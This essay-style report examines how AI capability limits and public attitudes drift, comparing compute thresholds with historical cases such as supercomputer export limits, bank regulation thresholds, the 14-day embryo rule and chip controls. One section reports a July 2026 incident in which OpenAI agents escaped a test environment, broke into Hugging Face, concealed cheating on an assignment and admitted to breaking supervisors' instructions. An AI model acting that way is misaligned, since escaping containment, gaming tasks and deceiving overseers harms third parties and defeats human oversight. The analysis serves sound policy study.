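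Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw a yes-or-no record of whether the water froze each winter rated the impact 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw temperatures. The average person who saw the yes-or-no record gave a higher rating than about 66% of those who saw the temperatures. Liu and colleagues think a yes-or-no record makes a gradual trend look like a sudden shift, because a run of frozen winters is followed by a run of winters with open water. But they measured reactions to a chart, and did not follow anyone through years of gradual change.

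A legal limit on AI also turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no record of whether a model has crossed the limit. The first model to cross may attract more attention than the steady growth that led up to it, because capability creep below the limit doesn't change the record.

### From individuals to institutions

People often judge a case by what they have seen recently, and warning them about this does not reliably stop them. But the participants in these studies judged alone, and most had no written standard to consult. An official who applies a compute limit doesn't have to remember it, because it is written in the law.

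Officials may still forget what the number stood for. Those who drafted the EU AI Act had some idea of what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do at the time. Their successors may know only what such a model can do now, and assume the law was always meant to allow that level of capability. This would be a shifting baseline in Pauly's sense, even though the legal text had not changed.

The meaning of a limit defined in words can shift more easily. If a law bans AI that "greatly exceeds" human ability, officials could come to read that phrase more loosely or more strictly depending on the systems they usually see, much as the students on the mock ethics board did.

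Institutions might reduce this drift or make it worse. Written reasons, appeals and outside reviewers can bring in people with different recent experience. But NASA had many reviews, and each one turned a tentative engineering judgement into an official decision that the next review could rely on. None of these experimenters tested groups that argue, keep records and answer to a legislature, so the size of the effect in a regulator is unknown.

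A higher limit does not prove that anyone's judgement has shifted. When France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold, their view of the danger may not have changed. To find a shifting baseline among officials, a researcher would have to ask them about the same system at different times and allow for what they had learned in between. If a model worried them in 2024 and no longer does in 2026, they may have grown used to it, or two years of use may have given them good reason to think it safe.

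## Whether people have grown used to more capable AI

A common worry about AI is that each advance makes the next one acceptable. If so, developers should by now treat things they once thought hazardous as routine, and the public should worry less as AI becomes familiar. Developers have relaxed several early precautions, in some cases for good reasons, but American surveys provide little evidence that public concern has faded.

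### Precautions that developers relaxed

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It therefore published only a much smaller version, a decision that *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls an "experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, when it released the full model, which is far less capable than models anyone can download today.

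Researchers had never agreed on the standard that appears to have slipped here. The Gradient published both sides of the argument, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The second article argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, though its author declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. The fear seems to have been misplaced for GPT-2 itself, and OpenAI had nine months of evidence when it reversed its decision. The general worry about machine-written deception was sounder, since spammers now use GPT-2's much better successors.

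Internet access became routine more gradually. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed cutting an advanced AI off from the outside world as one way to control it. In December 2021, OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that could search the web and follow links. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 seemed nowhere near capable enough to exploit this access dangerously, but that more capable models would pose more risk. In March 2023, OpenAI announced web browsing for ChatGPT, and most leading chatbots can now browse the web.

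OpenAI was probably right about GPT-3, but years of harmless browsing by weak models are poor evidence that strong ones will be harmless too. NASA flew much the same booster joint on every shuttle mission before Challenger, whereas AI developers replace the model every few months, so a good record with one model may not apply to the next.

The March 2023 announcement also included a tool that let ChatGPT write and run its own programs. Paying subscribers received it that July. OpenAI ran the programs in an isolated environment without internet access. That is a sound reason to relax, because the company had reduced the danger rather than just grown used to it. Some later tools have less protection. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, can work directly on a programmer's computer. By default it asks before running most commands, but the user can turn this off with a setting labelled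 as dangerous.

Letting AI work on long tasks unsupervised is the newest of these practices and the hardest to justify from past experience. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse, run code and work through a task by itself, though it asked the user before important steps such as a purchase. People who check every step can catch mistakes that nobody would notice while an agent works alone for hours. Most such tasks end without harm. But developers extended the practice to stronger models before anyone had a long record of how those models behave unsupervised, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

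Access to AI models has sometimes been tightened. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking ability (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). With GPT-2, the developer alone had decided to hold the model back.

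### What "AGI" and "superintelligence" have come to mean

People can also come to accept more capable AI by no longer calling it AI. John McCarthy used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 workshop proposal. By 1979, Douglas Hofstadter was quoting a saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Once a chess program or a route planner works reliably, people tend to think of it as ordinary software, so the standard for what counts as AI in everyday speech keeps rising.

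The standard for calling a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has moved both up and down. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposed a scale whose lowest level, "emerging AGI", already included ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company's new Astra model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That claim would be startling under the charter's definition, but under the lowest level of the DeepMind scale it was already true of ChatGPT in 2023. When a system finally meets a fixed definition, that is evidence of progress, and the word's meaning has drifted only if the speaker has lowered the standard.

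The meaning of "superintelligence" changed much faster, by government order. Bostrom had used the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and most AI companies still use it in roughly that sense. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that US documents would now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A week later he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that applies the change across the executive branch.

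The order's stated reason for the new term is that today's frontier systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. But it defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The legal definition covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, which probably includes spam filters.

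The use of "super intelligence" as a name for AI has spread unevenly. Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the term on an earnings call (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Lieu promised that Congress would use the new term only for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Several federal departments use both terms on the same web page.

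In November the Commerce Department applied the label to hardware. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on customers abroad who remotely use "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". American companies already sell these chips, and the government already controls their physical shipment.

The government's use of "superintelligence" for ordinary chatbots and chips already on the market could cause trouble for a ban. If Congress forbade anyone to build superintelligence without defining it, a developer could cite this usage and argue that Congress cannot have meant to outlaw those products. A judge would then have to invent the line between legal and illegal systems. A hostile official could cite the same usage to threaten almost any AI company. Voters might also mistake a proposed ban on superintelligence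 for a ban on ChatGPT, or come to find the word less alarming because they hear it every day.

A law with its own definition would avoid most of the legal problem, since courts apply the definition a statute gives. The executive order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. But the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). If Congress adopted a definition that broad, legislators writing a ban would do better to choose another word.

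### Concern among Americans since 2021

If familiarity made people comfortable with AI, concern should have fallen as its use spread. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The results appear in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
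|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and it has barely moved since. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cautions that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. That makes 2021 a slightly unreliable starting point, but Roser mentions no such difference for 2022, when the answers were much the same as in 2021.

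Small changes in wording can shift survey answers, so Roser also compared Pew's 2026 survey with four others that used random samples. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. The gap depended on the question, and only 9% were positive in each of the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle answer.

The best evidence that people have grown used to AI comes from a question Gallup has asked repeatedly, but the results support that conclusion only up to 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

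People became more negative about AI while it was becoming more familiar. The share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

In a survey in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 34% of heavy AI users viewed AI negatively, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Light use therefore does not seem to make people less negative. Heavy use may make people more comfortable with AI, but people who already like AI are also likely to use it more.

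The American trend isn't universal either. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). If using AI simply made people less afraid of it, we would expect the opposite, although rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

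Even so, people's baseline could have shifted while Pew's figures held steady. Pew asks about AI in general, which can do far more in 2026 than it could in 2023. If people judge AI by how much it has improved lately, their concern would stay level as long as AI kept improving at the same rate. A level of ability that alarmed them in 2023 might then no longer bother them, while newer abilities do.

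To test this, a pollster would have to ask about the same ability every time, such as whether a company should let software work unsupervised on the internet. Gallup comes closest with its questions about particular tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car and by five for giving medical advice. But those questions measure what people think AI can do, not what they would allow. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is some sign that expectations have lagged behind events.

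### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Axios reported that more than a thousand agents were involved, presumably many copies of the two models running at once. The agents were looking for answers to an assignment OpenAI had set them in a safety exercise. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

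Within days, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to cut off users, halt a model's work and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow, restrict or stop a system that might cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to report certain incidents and keep records for investigators. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

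The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. If only the final training run counted, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. That is between the European and Californian limits. If the price of computation halved, a developer could do twice as much training before the bill applied, so capability creep would occur even if training methods never improved. The revenue condition would also exempt a company that built a dangerous system but earned little from it.

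The speed of the response suggests that a shock can change what politicians will support, though Lieu and Moran had probably done some of the work beforehand. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the incident when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by early October the risk of AI escaping human control was "emerging as a more pressing concern", and that even leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown.

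The effect on public opinion is harder to find. In a poll from 24 to 28 September, two months after the disclosure, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published by the polling centre AP-NORC). But 63% had already told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), and YouGov (2026) reports a figure of 71% from a May poll.

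These questions differ too much to measure a small change. Pew's results include 16% who were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC results chose one of the three speeds. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 63 out of 84, or 75%, which is higher than AP-NORC's. So the polls give no evidence that the incident made more people think AI was moving too fast. The incident may have changed the kind of danger they had in mind. About eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A Quinnipiac poll that month, which Roser cites, found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result can show a rise, because there are no earlier answers to the same questions for comparison.

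The shock also did not keep more capable systems off the market. OpenAI released Astra the same day Sanders announced his bill, about six weeks after Lieu and Moran introduced theirs. Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. In early December, Sanders was still asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. By then, the federal government was using the word "superintelligence" for all AI.

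## How pressure moves a legal limit

A legal limit can rise while the public stays as worried as ever, because most people take no part in setting it, while companies that would profit from a higher limit usually do. Economists and lawyers have described several ways that pressure from companies works, and the histories of older limits on computer exports, large banks and embryo research give some idea of which of these ways matter most.

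### A few big winners and many small losers

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organise better than large ones. When a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Three companies can overcome this because each has a lot to gain and would notice if another stopped contributing, but millions of citizens usually can't.

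Suppose a higher limit on AI would earn three developers $300 million each and expose 300 million people to a risk that costs each of them $5. The public would lose $1.5 billion, which is more than the $900 million the developers would gain. But each developer could sensibly spend $20 million lobbying for the higher limit, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $5.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, offering politicians votes and money in return. In one test, he compared the maximum truck weights that US states set in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances. States with better roads also had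 higher limits, which suggests that the limits partly served their official purpose of protecting roads.

The railways wanted a low limit, so industry doesn't always push for higher ones. A large AI developer might also welcome a costly rule that its smaller rivals could barely afford. David Sacks made a similar complaint about a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Olson and Stigler help predict who will lobby, but what those groups ask for depends on their business.

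### When rivals abroad can supply the product

A company that faces an export limit often argues that a foreign rival can sell the same product. This argument came up again when the US government loosened its AI chip controls in 2025. If it is true, the company loses sales and the buyer still gets the product. Raising the limit is then a correction, because the old limit no longer serves its purpose.

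The argument holds only if the foreign product exists, works about as well and is available in sufficient numbers, and if the rival's own government allows the sale. Companies also tend to make the argument about next year's products, which nobody can inspect yet. It can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that raises its limit in the expectation that others will do the same gives them a reason to follow.

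Foreign supply is a weaker argument against a ban on building something than against an export control. An export control is meant to keep a product from a particular buyer, so a second seller defeats it. A ban on a dangerous AI system is meant to prevent the system from existing, and if the system would endanger everyone, a second builder adds to the danger. A government might still want to build the system first because it fears what a rival would do with it. That argument is about who should hold the power and doesn't show that the system is safe to build.

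### How one increase leads to another

The law professor Eugene Volokh uses "slippery slope" to mean any process by which one decision makes a later one more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), he argued that there are many such processes and that they work in quite different ways.

Allowing one step can make the next one cheaper. A city that has paid for street cameras can add face recognition at little extra cost, so a proposal that once looked too expensive becomes affordable. Similarly, once a country has let companies build data centres for 10^25 FLOP training runs, much of what they need to reach 10^26 is already paid for.

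A law can also change what people believe. Volokh suggests that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are sound. If the law permits 10^26 FLOP, they may assume that somebody checked whether that was safe. And raising a limit can change the political balance for the next decision, because companies that grow rich under the higher limit have more money to spend on raising it again.

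The most familiar process is what Volokh calls small change tolerance, in which people let a change pass because it seems too minor to fight. Suppose a campaign against an increase costs its opponents $2 million, and each 20% increase does them $1 million of harm. They would sensibly ignore each increase. After ten increases, the limit would be about 6.2 times its original level (1.2^10), and the opponents would have suffered $10 million of harm that a single $2 million campaign for a fixed limit might have prevented.

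Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, doubted that slippery slopes are as common as people claim. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), he distinguished the decision at hand from the "danger case", the later decision that opponents fear. Their argument depends on a prediction that the first decision makes the second more likely, and they need evidence for that prediction. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes his conclusion that such claims "deserve to be viewed skeptically". It adds the example of the US government's power to tax, which in theory allows an income tax of 100% but creates no slope because no government has any reason to impose one.

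Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, note that people who make a slippery slope argument claim only that a later step becomes more likely, and that step may still be unlikely. If each increase in a limit has a 70% chance of leading to another, the chance that five more follow is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Some of those increases might also have happened without the first.

Volokh points out that people may reject a change they think is right because they fear it will lead to one they think is wrong. For that reason, a regulator who discovered that a limit was ten times too strict might leave it in place and keep forbidding harmless models.

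### Lines with an obvious place to stop

Some limits withstand pressure better than others. The economist Thomas Schelling offered a reason in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The station was a good choice only because each person expected the other to think of it.

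Schelling thought that limits in war work in a similar way. Two enemies can both observe a rule of "no gas" without negotiating it, but "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, and neither side can guess the other's answers. An army that uses a little gas therefore gives its enemy no reason to expect it to stop there.

A limit on training compute has few such stopping places. If a government raises its limit from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nothing about the new figure makes it a better place to stop than 3 × 10^25. Round numbers help a little, but the next power of ten allows ten times as much computation. A memorable number may also be far from the point where the danger begins.

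### US limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, US officials rated exported computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. They restricted fast machines because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. The table shows the speed above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a US licence. The first two figures are instead the speeds at which officials classed a machine as a supercomputer, and buyers in China needed a licence for many slower machines too.

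| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1993 | 195 | |
| 1993 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The sequence comes from official notices, starting with *Computers* (1994) from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress. The limit rose 974-fold in about eight years. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, that would have justified roughly a 40-fold rise over the same period, to about 7,900 MTOPS. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original limit may already have been out of date and manufacturers were also putting more processors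 into each machine.

Officials raised the limit to 7,000 MTOPS to keep control of the computers that mattered most to them while giving up control of those they thought they could no longer restrict. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, while those of 10,000 or more had a significant number of strategic uses.

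The evidence that the machines were uncontrollable was thin. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the government had relied on a Stanford University study that offered no empirical evidence for the claim. Foreign supply was also weaker than the government assumed. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. GAO concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy even a 2,000 MTOPS computer from foreign sources without restrictions.

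A better argument for raising the limit was that buyers could link slower machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of ordinary components that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A month later the government raised the limit to 85,000, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave clusters as part of the reason. But experts told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 also concluded that clusters did not match single high-performance machines.

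The last increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Companies told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would win the sales unless the limit was raised. The president's report to Congress named ten companies as producers of these servers. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. Commerce officials had not studied foreign supply themselves because, they said, industry had made its case informally. Defense officials told GAO that the choice of 190,000 was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control.

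This is close to what Stigler would have predicted. The companies had a direct interest in the answer and supplied most of the evidence. The department responsible for checking that evidence said it lacked the resources. Little money was at stake at the time. Exporters applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001, and the government approved 15. But the companies saw China as their most important market in the long term.

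As the United States raised its thresholds for controlling computer exports, its allies raised theirs. In 1993 the United States wanted a supercomputer threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and would accept only 1,500. In December 2000 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 33 countries coordinate export controls, raised its threshold from 6,500 to 28,000 to match American rules, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The United States then raised its own threshold to 190,000, which gave its exporters an advantage over those in countries still at 28,000. The forum revised its list in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) lists the common threshold as 190,000 too. American officials had justified their increases partly by the threat of foreign supply, but those increases gave foreign governments a reason to permit more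 exports.

Small change tolerance explains much less, because even the smallest of the seven increases was 40% and Congress noticed them. In 1997, after American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress required the president to justify each increase by reporting on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found the reports inadequate in 1999, 2000 and 2002, and again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The limits still rose because an inadequate report did not block an increase.

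Some of these increases were clearly corrections. By 2001 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so the limit of 1,500 would have covered machines in any electronics shop. The later increases look more like erosion. The limit passed 10,000 in 1999, although a 2001 Energy Department report still found that computers at that level would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. When the limit was 190,000, GAO reported that machines within it could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's own computing needs. The State Department replied that nobody could control such computers any more. If so, it would have been more honest to say that the control had failed, because the machines were no less useful for weapons than before.

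### The threshold for large banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to pass stress tests, hold more cash-like assets and plan for their own failure. The rules were meant to stop the collapse of a large bank from endangering the financial system.

Many people thought $50 billion was too low because it covered regional banks whose failure would do little damage elsewhere. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, agreed, and he later joined the board of Signature Bank, which would also benefit from a higher threshold. In May 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 it wrote fairly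 light rules for most of them.

Silicon Valley Bank was among the banks that had asked for the change. In 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, told a Senate committee that it would soon cross the old threshold and did not pose the risks the law was meant to address. By the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

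The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, put most of the blame on the bank's managers and on supervisors who saw problems and acted too slowly. But it also blamed the 2019 rules and a shift in policy that had made supervisors less assertive. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The bank would have had to fix the shortfall or explain it.

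Defenders of the 2018 law reply that it never required the Fed to be lenient with a bank of this size. They also note that the Fed's main stress test for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, so passing it would have shown little about the risk that ruined the bank. And no ordinary stock of liquid assets would comfortably cover the loss of a quarter of deposits in one day. These are good reasons to doubt that the old threshold would have saved the bank, though it would have given supervisors more chances to step in.

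The causes of the failures are disputed, but officials judged that the failure of banks well below $250 billion could endanger the financial system, which is what the original threshold existed to prevent. On 12 March the government used an exception for threats to the financial system to guarantee all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit. It did the same for Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets.

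Some increase was still reasonable. The US economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached about $69 billion. Even $100 billion might have passed as a generous correction. Congress instead raised the threshold fivefold, to $250 billion, in a single step and after an open debate. The banks' concentrated interest and a plausible complaint about the old number were enough to produce an increase of that size.

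### Fourteen days for embryos

Britain's limit on embryo research, which has had a very different history, bars anyone from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025). The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body will form, and it appears at about the time an embryo can no longer split into twins. A government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

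Warnock wanted a number that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14." But she denied having chosen it arbitrarily. The biological marker gave people a reason for the number that they could state and remember, and many other countries adopted the same limit. In Schelling's terms, it became the point where everyone expected everyone else to stop.

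The limit also held for so long because nobody could reach it for the law's first quarter of a century. Researchers could not keep embryos alive for 14 days until new techniques appeared in 2016. Pressure soon followed, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) dropped its blanket prohibition on growing embryos past 14 days. Its new guidelines called for public discussion and allowed case-by-case review where the public supported such work and the law permitted it. The guidelines bind researchers as a professional standard but cannot override a country's law.

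In 2024 the UK's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Parliament has not done so. According to a 2026 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, no longer because the technology fails. The limit has stayed at 14 days for ten years in which scientists could have grown embryos for longer.

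The scientists who want a longer limit are few and well organised, so Olson's theory would suggest a quicker defeat for the 14-day rule. But many of their opponents also belong to small, well-organised groups, and some object to all embryo research on religious or moral grounds. HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson also described people who accept the present rule and want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for a longer limit. Changing the rule in Britain requires a vote in Parliament, where all of these groups can make their case.

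Whether an extension would erode the limit or correct it depends on what the limit is for. The Warnock committee wanted to permit useful research while recognising that a human embryo has a special status. Better techniques have no bearing on that status, but they make longer research more valuable, because scientists know little about the period after 14 days and could learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. A vote for 28 days on those grounds would strike a new balance between the same two aims, and its supporters would have to defend it openly. They could partly answer the worry that the limit would keep rising, since after about four weeks researchers can study donated tissue from ended pregnancies and have less need for embryos grown in a laboratory.

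Critics can fairly reply that a limit means little if people reconsider it as soon as it starts to forbid something. Any limit on AI set beyond current capabilities could face the same problem. Companies that cannot yet cross it might find it easy to accept, so their agreement would be weak evidence of how they would behave once they could cross it.

### A ban that held

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have since joined it. No government has weakened its wording, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale.

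Blinding laser weapons were within reach when countries agreed to ban them. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the US Army was about to buy a laser weapon but cancelled it that same month. The ban therefore covered something feasible, unlike the 14-day limit on embryo research, which at first prohibited something no one could do.

Its wording gave armies little reason to oppose it. They could keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. They could also keep "dazzlers", which temporarily impair sight. No large industry depended on selling blinding weapons, and every army had soldiers whom such weapons might blind. The line between temporary and permanent blindness also has the quality Schelling described, because a government that proposed allowing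 slightly more permanent blindness could hardly expect others to see where it would stop.

The line still leaves some room for gaming. A dazzler can cause lasting injury at close range, and whether a weapon was "specifically designed" to blind depends partly on the manufacturer's intentions. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American pilots, which China denied. Low demand may explain the restraint as much as the law does, since armies have many other ways to disable an enemy.

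A ban on superintelligence would face much stronger demand for what it prohibits. Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to more capable AI, and governments regard it as a source of military power, so the pressure would be more like that on the computer and bank limits. Lawmakers could copy the laser ban by still allowing the AI products that companies and armies value most. That would work only if those products can stay valuable without becoming superintelligent. The laser ban avoids this problem because improving a rangefinder does not turn it into a blinding weapon.

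## The loosening of US chip export controls in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nine months later it was considering licences for the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast. Nvidia lobbied for the change, much as Olson and Stigler would have predicted, but China's government also applied pressure by restricting minerals that American factories needed. In November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia, the US government tightened some of the controls again.

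### The first reversals

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule let 18 allies keep buying advanced AI chips freely, set national caps for most other countries, and kept China almost entirely shut out. The caps were meant partly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips, or renting time on them, through third countries.

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. BIS argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by ranking them below others. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule since January, and Gulf governments wanted more chips than it allowed. On the day of the announcement, President Trump was in Saudi Arabia, where American companies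 were unveiling large chip sales.

The objection about friendly countries had merit, since the rule grouped Switzerland and Poland with countries that had a real smuggling problem. BIS could have addressed the objection by keeping the caps only where diversion was likely. Instead, it gave sellers a list of warning signs to look for in customers, and did not write stricter rules for the riskiest countries until 18 months later.

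Nvidia said on 14 July that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20, which would let sales to China resume. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump a few days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to trade talks over rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars and weapons and which China had been withholding.

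None of these arguments addressed the government's concern in April that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A chip's rank among Nvidia's products is an especially poor test. Nvidia releases faster chips nearly every year, so any chip eventually becomes its fourth best without becoming less useful to an army. The argument about dependence is more serious, but it holds only if China's government lets the dependence continue.

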